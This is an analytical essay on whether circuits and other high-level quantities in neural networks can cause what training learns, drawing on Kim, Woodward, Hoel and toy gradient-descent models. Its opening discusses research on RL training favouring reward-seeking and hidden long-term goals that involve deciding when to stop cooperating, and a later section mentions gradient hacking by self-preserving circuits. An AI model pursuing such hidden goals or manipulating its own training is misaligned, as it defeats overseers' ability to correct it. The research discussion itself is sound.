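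Suppose practice in one environment gives a tenth of its benefit to each of the others. With 101 environments, an approach then improves 11 times as fast as it would with one, because in each environment it gains 1 unit from practice there and 100 × 0.1 = 10 units from practice in the others. A local method that doesn't carry over improves no faster than it would with one environment. Shared pathways had much the same advantage over separate ones in networks that translate between languages. In the toy model, reward-seeking can win even from a very low starting probability if there are enough environments, it starts with an advantage in skill, and it carries over at least as well as the local methods.

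Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a more formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it in several RL set-ups. The framework predicts that more varied training favours general strategies even when total computation stays fixed. If 10,000 training steps are split evenly across 10 environments, a strategy specific to one environment gets 1,000 steps of practice. With 1,000 environments, it gets only 10, while a strategy that works everywhere still gets all 10,000.

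Neither argument applies only to reward-seeking. One reader of *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic also carries over between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training could therefore strengthen honest general skills just as much, and the toy model leaves out the possibility that getting better at a task honestly also helps a model that reasons about reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also distinguishes a model that just seeks to do well in training from one that does so to pursue a hidden long-term goal. Both have a goal that applies everywhere, but the hidden goal requires extra reasoning about when to stop cooperating. If the model never uses that reasoning during training, nothing reinforces it, and it may fade.

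## Can a high-level structure be a cause of what a network learns?

A program that trains a network computes each weight's next value from the current weights, the batch of data and the learning rule. It doesn't need to compute how strong the induction circuit is or whether the model has a concept of a villain. These are macrovariables, meaning high-level quantities computed from many weights. When researchers transplanted circuits or steered personas, later learning changed, but each intervention also changed many weights or their gradients. A sceptic can therefore say that the weights caused the whole effect and that "circuit" is only a convenient name for some of them.

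### The exclusion argument

Philosophers have a similar problem with minds. If processes in the brain are enough to make someone eat a peach, it is unclear what wanting the peach adds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* credits Jaegwon Kim with the fullest statement of this problem. Applied to a training run, his argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The weights and data at step 1,000 are sufficient to produce the weights at step 1,001.
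2. The weights at step 1,000 fix the strength of the circuit, but the strength isn't the same thing as any one setting of the weights, because many settings give the same strength.
3. An effect doesn't normally have two separate sufficient causes. Two bullets may hit someone at the same moment, but it would be odd if every training step involved such a coincidence.
4. So the weights do all the causing, and the strength of the circuit does none.

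The second premise looks right for induction circuits, since Fittschen and colleagues found them in different heads in different runs.

But the argument also applies to weights. A weight is a number that a computer stores as electric charge, and many arrangements of charge can store the same number. By the same reasoning, only the charges are causes. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) describes this as causal power draining away to the lowest level of a system. Hardly anyone would conclude that changing a weight has no effect on a network's output. Anyone who accepts weights as causes but not circuits therefore needs a test that distinguishes the two.

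Raatikainen (2018) argues that Kim's premises don't fit any systematic theory of causation. They fit the interventionist theory particularly badly, because interventions at two levels can both change the same effect. The third premise treats causes as if the contribution of one left less for another to contribute.

### Causes in proportion to their effects

Stephen Yablo replies to Kim that a cause should be proportionate to its effect, with enough detail to account for it and no more. *Explanatory Autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) discusses Yablo's example of a pigeon that has been trained to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet target. The scarlet colour did make the pigeon peck, but "the target was red" is a better explanation, because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too.

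The transplant experiment by Fittschen and colleagues has a similar form, since a model with a handwritten induction circuit did as well as the full donor. Having a particular set of weights is like the target being scarlet, and having a working induction circuit is like the target being red.

But proportionality is hard to define. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) invented a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet targets and not at cyan ones, so this variable matches the effect perfectly, but it is clearly a worse explanation than redness. Woodward accepted that his earlier definition failed here, and he now compares explanations by how much of the real pattern of dependence they convey. The scarlet–cyan explanation is true but incomplete, because it doesn't cover crimson or blue targets.

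Franklin-Hall also objects that interventionist standards may favour explanations so general that they are almost empty. A macrovariable defined as "whatever makes this network learn quickly" would be perfectly proportionate to fast learning but would explain nothing. To avoid this, an experimenter has to measure a circuit's strength without looking at later learning, for instance by how much its heads attend to the right token.

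Another dispute is whether high-level explanations are better in themselves or only easier for people to use. Woodward argues that an explanation has to show how the effect depends on its causes, not just that it follows in principle from a deeper theory. In the 1950s, Richard Feynman said he didn't understand superconductivity, although he had helped create the theory that governs electrons. Similarly, a complete record of every weight and gradient contains the whole history of a training run, but a reader could go through it without learning what would have happened if the data had contained less repetition.

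### When the details stop mattering

Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* gives a more precise condition for a high-level variable to be a cause. An intervention that sets the variable to a given value must have the same effect, or the same probabilities of effects, however the lower-level details realise that value. For example, a gas at a given temperature and volume has nearly the same pressure however its individual molecules are moving.

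Total cholesterol is a standard example of a variable without a single well-defined effect. A drug can raise it by raising LDL, which is bad for the heart, or by raising HDL, which isn't, so the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which one rises.

To test this condition in training, researchers can build several networks with the same value of a macrovariable but different weights, train them all on the same data, and compare what they learn. They can then repeat the experiment with a different value. The macrovariable meets the condition if changing its value alters later learning, but changing the weights while holding its value fixed doesn't.

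For example, take a linear network with 100 hidden neurons, one input and one output. Neuron i has an incoming weight aᵢ and an outgoing weight bᵢ, and the network trains on input 1 with target 1. Define two macrovariables:

u = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …  and  K = a₁² + b₁² + a₂² + b₂² + …

Here u is the output and K is the tangent kernel. With error r = 1 − u and step size η, one step of gradient descent gives

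u_new = (1 + η²r²)u + ηrK

K_new = (1 + η²r²)K + 4ηru

Two numbers, the output u and K, predict all later outputs, and the other details of the 200 weights make no difference. So u and K together pass the test, though u alone fails it, as the two-weight network showed.

Whether they pass also depends on the learning rule. Suppose one network has all 200 weights at 0.01, and another has a single neuron with both weights at 0.1 and all its other weights at zero. Both have u = 0.01 and K = 0.02, so gradient descent raises their outputs equally. Suppose instead that the rule uses only the sign of each slope and moves every weight with a nonzero slope by 0.001, roughly as Adam does. The first network's output then rises by 0.0021 and the second's by only 0.0002. The change in output now also depends on how the weights are spread across neurons, which u and K don't capture. A macrovariable that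 works well for gradient descent can therefore fail for Adam, even with the same network and data.

### Do real circuits pass?

A circuit's strength is usually defined by what the circuit does, and this definition fails the strict test. An attention head compares queries with keys by multiplying them. If an experimenter multiplies a head's query weights by ten and divides its key weights by ten, the head attends exactly as before. But the gradient for the key weights becomes ten times larger, so the head will learn differently. The invisible weight structure in Ger and Barak's recurrent networks causes the same problem.

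One remedy is to add the missing quantity to the macrovariable, as K was added to u. The other is to consider only weights that ordinary training produces. Woodward requires only that all or almost all ways of realising a value have the same effect. If networks trained from standard starting weights rarely have queries ten times too large, such cases may not matter much in practice.

*Autonomy generalised* builds on Woodward's work to argue that high-level facts can screen off some lower-level details while others still matter. This partial screening off is probably the most realistic hope for a neural network. For example, later learning might depend on the size of the weights in the head that carries an induction circuit, but not on which of several similar heads that is.

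The transplant experiment is a partial test, because the donor's circuit and the handwritten one had different weights but similar effects. However, these are only two versions, and the researchers wrote the second using statistics measured on the first, so the two may have been alike in more than strength. The BERT experiment changed the strength of syntactic attention but didn't hold it fixed while changing which heads supplied it. One could extend the experiment by penalising syntactic attention in all but a chosen set of heads, rewarding it in those until it reached its usual level, and repeating this with other sets. If grammatical ability developed similarly each time, there would be much stronger evidence that syntactic attention is a cause.

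### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. Researchers mostly apply it to trained networks. For example, they might hypothesize that a network that adds three numbers first adds the first two and stores the result in a particular group of neurons. To test this, they run the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6. Then they run it on 1, 2, 3 again, but replace the activity of those neurons with their activity from the second run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. The simple model is a good abstraction if such swaps have the predicted result for many inputs.

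To apply the idea to training, researchers would need a function τ that computes the macrovariables from the weights θ, and a high-level learning rule G that predicts their next values. The two should satisfy

τ(θ_new) ≈ G(τ(θ), data)

In words, training the network for a step and then measuring the circuit should give the same result as measuring the circuit first and then applying the high-level rule. This should also hold after an intervention on the circuit. In the 100-neuron network, τ gives u and K, G is the pair of equations above, and the match is exact. The equations for the modes of a deep linear network are another example, provided the starting weights are suitably aligned and balanced.

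For transformers, the closest thing to a rule like G is perhaps the small four-vector model that Singh and colleagues used to describe competing strategies. To make it a full abstraction, they would have to specify how to compute the four vectors from a real transformer's weights at every training step.

Training raises several difficulties that a finished network doesn't:

- The function τ has to work before the circuit exists. In a finished model, one can point to the heads that perform induction, but in a random model there may be nothing to point to yet.
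- Errors build up. If the high-level rule overestimates growth by 0.1% at each step and the error compounds, the prediction is 2.7 times too large after 1,000 steps.
- Swapping activity affects one run on one input, while a change to the weights stays in the network and later gradients can undo or amplify it.
- With Adam, the high-level rule may also have to account for the running averages of past gradients.

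An approximate rule could still be useful if it came with a stated range of data, learning rates and training steps over which it works.

### Changing one circuit at a time

The interventionist test requires a change to X that affects Y only through X. This is difficult in principle for circuits, because changing a circuit's strength means changing some weights, and those weights also affect later learning. Interventionists generally reply that the weights aren't a separate route to later learning, because they make up the circuit's strength, just as molecular motion makes up temperature. Scientists accept experiments on temperature even though heating something also speeds up its molecules. This reply seems right, as long as the experimenter changes only the weights that matter to the circuit and the result doesn't depend on how they change them.

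The practical difficulty is more serious, because circuits share weights. Suppose a model represents three features as arrows in a plane, 120° apart. A component that detects the first feature by projecting onto its arrow also responds to the other two, with a strength of −0.5. Increasing the component's weight along that arrow by 0.2, to strengthen its response to the first feature, therefore changes its response to each of the others by −0.1.

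*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies this problem in a one-layer transformer. The model's components communicate through a list of numbers that is too short to give each feature its own direction, so the effective connections between features overlap as well. Two features that never occur together in the data can still be strongly connected, and that connection is either useless or harmful. An experimenter who follows the connections to find a circuit might include parts that don't contribute to it.

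Researchers disagree somewhat about how tangled trained networks are. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence of tangling in InceptionV1, an early image network. He reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture make 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

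But a neuron that is easy to interpret can still be hard to change without side effects. One neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe, in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, promotes the word "John" both for the writer of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Switching it off would interfere with both facts. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. An intervention on a single concept may therefore have to change many neurons, each of which does something else on other inputs.

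Because of this, it may sometimes be impossible to change a circuit without changing anything else. The next best option is to measure the side effects. Two interventions might weaken a circuit equally but disrupt different neighbouring features. If later learning changes by the same amount in both cases, the circuit is more likely to be the cause than the neighbouring features are.

### Causal emergence

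Erik Hoel goes further than Woodward and argues that a high-level description can contain more causal information than the complete low-level one. He calls this causal emergence.

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, measures causation by effective information. An experimenter sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and watches what it does next. Effective information is how much, on average, knowing the chosen state reduces uncertainty about the next one:

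effective information = uncertainty about the next state − average uncertainty once the current state is known

One of his examples is a system with four states. If the system is in any of the first three, it moves at random to one of those three. If it is in the fourth, it always stays there.

If the experimenter chooses each state a quarter of the time, all four next states are equally likely, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing that the system started in one of the first three leaves log₂3, or 1.585 bits, and this happens three quarters of the time. Knowing that it started in the fourth leaves none. The effective information is

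2 − ¾ × 1.585 = 0.81 bits

If the first three states are treated as a single state, "mixing", the system has two states and never leaves whichever it is in. If the experimenter puts the system in each state half of the time, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state, and knowing the current state removes all of it. The simpler description therefore has 1 bit of effective information, 0.19 bits more than the original.

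Hoel compares this to sending messages over a noisy line. Using all four states as symbols would cause frequent errors, because the first three get scrambled. Using only "mixing" and "fixed" leaves fewer symbols but prevents errors. Claude Shannon showed in the 1940s that the rate of reliable communication depends on how often the sender uses each symbol, and Hoel's idea is that a high-level description is a better choice of code.

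Grouping can raise effective information even in a system without randomness. Hoel also describes a deterministic network of six logic gates. Many of its states lead to the same next state, so its effective information is only 2.43 bits. Grouping the gates suitably raises this to 3 bits.

### Where the extra information comes from

An obvious objection is that the two calculations used different interventions. In the first, the experimenter chose the three mixing states three quarters of the time in total, and in the second, only half of the time. If the interventions are the same, the difference disappears:

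| Share of interventions on the mixing states | Information with four states | Information with two states |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |

The whole gain came from choosing the fourth state more often. In general, grouping states throws away distinctions, so with matched interventions the high-level description can never contain more information than the low-level one.

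Hoel replies that natural processes can also intervene on a system, with their own statistical regularities, and that some of these regularities may correspond to the high-level description. For a neural network, this suggests using the weights that real training runs produce, rather than all possible weights equally often. That distribution would be less arbitrary, but it doesn't restore the high-level description's advantage, because it would apply to both descriptions.

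He has also tried to show that the result doesn't depend on one measure. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, examined more than a dozen measures from philosophy, statistics, psychology and other fields, and found causal emergence with all of them. They explain this by showing that the measures are built from sufficiency, which is how reliably a cause produces its effect, and necessity, which is how unlikely the effect is without that cause. This makes the measures' agreement weaker evidence, since if grouping states raises sufficiency and necessity, it will tend to raise anything built from them.

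One version of the revised theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0* scores a system from 0 to 1 by adding determinism (how predictable the next state is) to specificity (how much different states lead to different results) and subtracting 1. Each level's contribution is the amount it adds to the score as the description goes from detailed to simple. In the four-state example, the score is 0.41 with four states, 0.58 after grouping two of the mixing states, and 1.00 after grouping all three, so the first grouping contributes 0.17 and the second 0.42. In this scheme, high-level causes add to low-level ones instead of replacing them. Hoel calls a system complex if many levels make substantial contributions.

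Hoel still recommends choosing all the states at each level equally often, but he shows that the new score can rise even with matched interventions. In the four-state example with 75% of interventions on the mixing states, it rises from 0.41 to 0.81. However, the score can be rewritten as the information divided by the most information the description could hold. The information is 0.81 bits in both cases, so the entire rise comes from the divisor falling from 2 bits to 1.

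I think this partly answers the objection. Dividing by the number of possibilities makes sense for someone who wants to control a system, because a switch with two positions that always work may be more useful than a dial with four positions that mostly don't work. But the score then measures how reliable a description's causes are for its size. It doesn't show that the high level has any effect the low level doesn't already produce, so it doesn't refute Kim.

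Causal emergence in training can also depend on what counts as noise. If the order of the data is fixed and the steps are small enough, each setting of the weights leads to exactly one next setting, and no two lead to the same one. Hoel acknowledges that causal emergence vanishes in such a system. If the order is random, the same weights can lead to many next settings, and emergence becomes possible again. So whether a circuit is causally emergent could depend on whether the researcher knows the random seed. That is acceptable if the measure is meant to capture how useful a description is, but strange if it is meant to identify real causes.

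### Downward causation

Downward causation means that something at a higher level affects something at a lower one. Woodward gives the example of the voltage across a neuron's membrane, which affects the ion channels embedded in it. He stresses that the cause and effect are variables, not objects. A change in the voltage can open a channel, but it makes little sense to say that the membrane causes its own parts. Similarly, a circuit's strength at step 1,000 might affect the weights of one of its heads at step 2,000, though the circuit doesn't cause the head itself.

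Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) use information theory to define downward causation in *Reconciling emergences*. A high-level feature exerts downward causation if it predicts something about the future of an individual part that no single part predicts. In their example, a system has several bits that start with random values. At each step, the first bit becomes 1 if the number of ones was even and 0 if it was odd, and the other bits become random. With three bits, knowing whether the number of ones is even is enough to predict the first bit's next value, but knowing any one or two of the bits gives no information about it.

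They distinguish this from causal decoupling, in which the high-level feature predicts only its own future. This happens, for example, if a system of bits tends to preserve whether its number of ones is even or odd but is otherwise random. You can then predict whether the number will be even or odd, but not the value of any individual bit.

Ordinary gradient descent can produce something similar to the first example. Suppose each weight in the earlier network with output abc starts at 0.1 or −0.1 at random. Since a moves at the rate bc(1 − abc), it rises if b and c have the same sign and falls if they have opposite signs. Neither sign alone gives any information about which way a will move, but their product determines it. By this standard, downward causation in neural networks is common and not mysterious.

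The definition given by Rosas and colleagues is also compatible with Kim's exclusion argument. They require that a high-level feature predict nothing more once the complete state of the system is known. They compare the feature with the parts taken separately, or in groups up to a chosen size, while Kim compares it with all of the parts together. For observational data, they also understand causation as the ability to predict, so an experimenter would still have to change the feature to rule out a common cause. Their definition does show that studying weights one at a time can miss an influence that a high-level variable makes obvious.

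### Circuits as units of selection

If circuits can be causes, training might be described as natural selection among them. On this view, circuits that reduce the loss grow, other circuits shrink or stay small, and they all compete to reduce the remaining error. Some writers have also speculated that circuits could influence the gradient to preserve themselves, which they call gradient hacking.

The equations partly support the comparison. Suppose two parallel paths in a linear network contribute u₁ and u₂ to an output with a target of 1. If each path has two weights that start equal, then under gradient flow

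du₁/dt = 2u₁(1 − u₁ − u₂)

and likewise for u₂. Each path grows in proportion to its own size, like a population, and stops growing when the error runs out.

However, both paths always grow by the same percentage. If they start at 0.002 and 0.001, they end at 0.67 and 0.33. The larger is still twice the size of the smaller, so competition for the error has not selected one over the other. With three weights in each path, growth depends on a higher power of u, so the stronger path grows by a larger percentage. The same starting strengths then lead to about 0.97 and 0.03, a ratio of 28 to 1. Whether gradient descent selects one path over another can therefore depend on the number of layers.

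Gradient descent also differs from biology in that it doesn't copy or discard circuits. A component that stops affecting the loss gets no gradient, so without weight decay its weights don't change.

A deeper problem is how to define the competing units. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) started with the idea of circuits as units of selection and came to think that it takes the hardest part for granted. The essay argues that the idea makes very different predictions depending on what counts as a circuit and as its environment, and that the obvious choices don't seem consistent with each other.

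For example, Singh and colleagues studied two strategies that shared a second layer. If the competing units are whole strategies, in-context learning lost. If they are layers, only the first layers competed, and the second layer survived whichever strategy was ahead. Both descriptions fit the same run, but they lead to different predictions about which weights will survive.

The usual definition of a circuit, as components that together carry out a computation, doesn't help much in deciding whether a circuit can be a cause of what a network learns. The discussion *What is a circuit in interpretability* notes that in practice researchers find circuits by looking for components associated with a task and ablating them, and it suggests defining a circuit instead as a sequence of operations on features. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues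 turned the usual idea into formal criteria, including whether the circuit preserves the model's behaviour and whether it contains unnecessary parts. These criteria are sensible for explaining a finished model, but a set of attention heads could meet them all and still not grow, shrink or respond to new data as a unit.

CarolusRenniusVitellius proposes the reverse approach, which is to look for the parts of a network that training selects together and call those circuits. This is close to looking for macrovariables that follow their own learning rule, as u and K do. In the 100-neuron network, this search would find two quantities spread across every weight, and nothing that looks like a circuit in the usual sense.

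Growing together isn't sufficient evidence of a shared circuit, though, because two unrelated circuits might both develop when the model reaches a certain kind of text. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter could suppress one during training and see whether the other still develops at the usual time.
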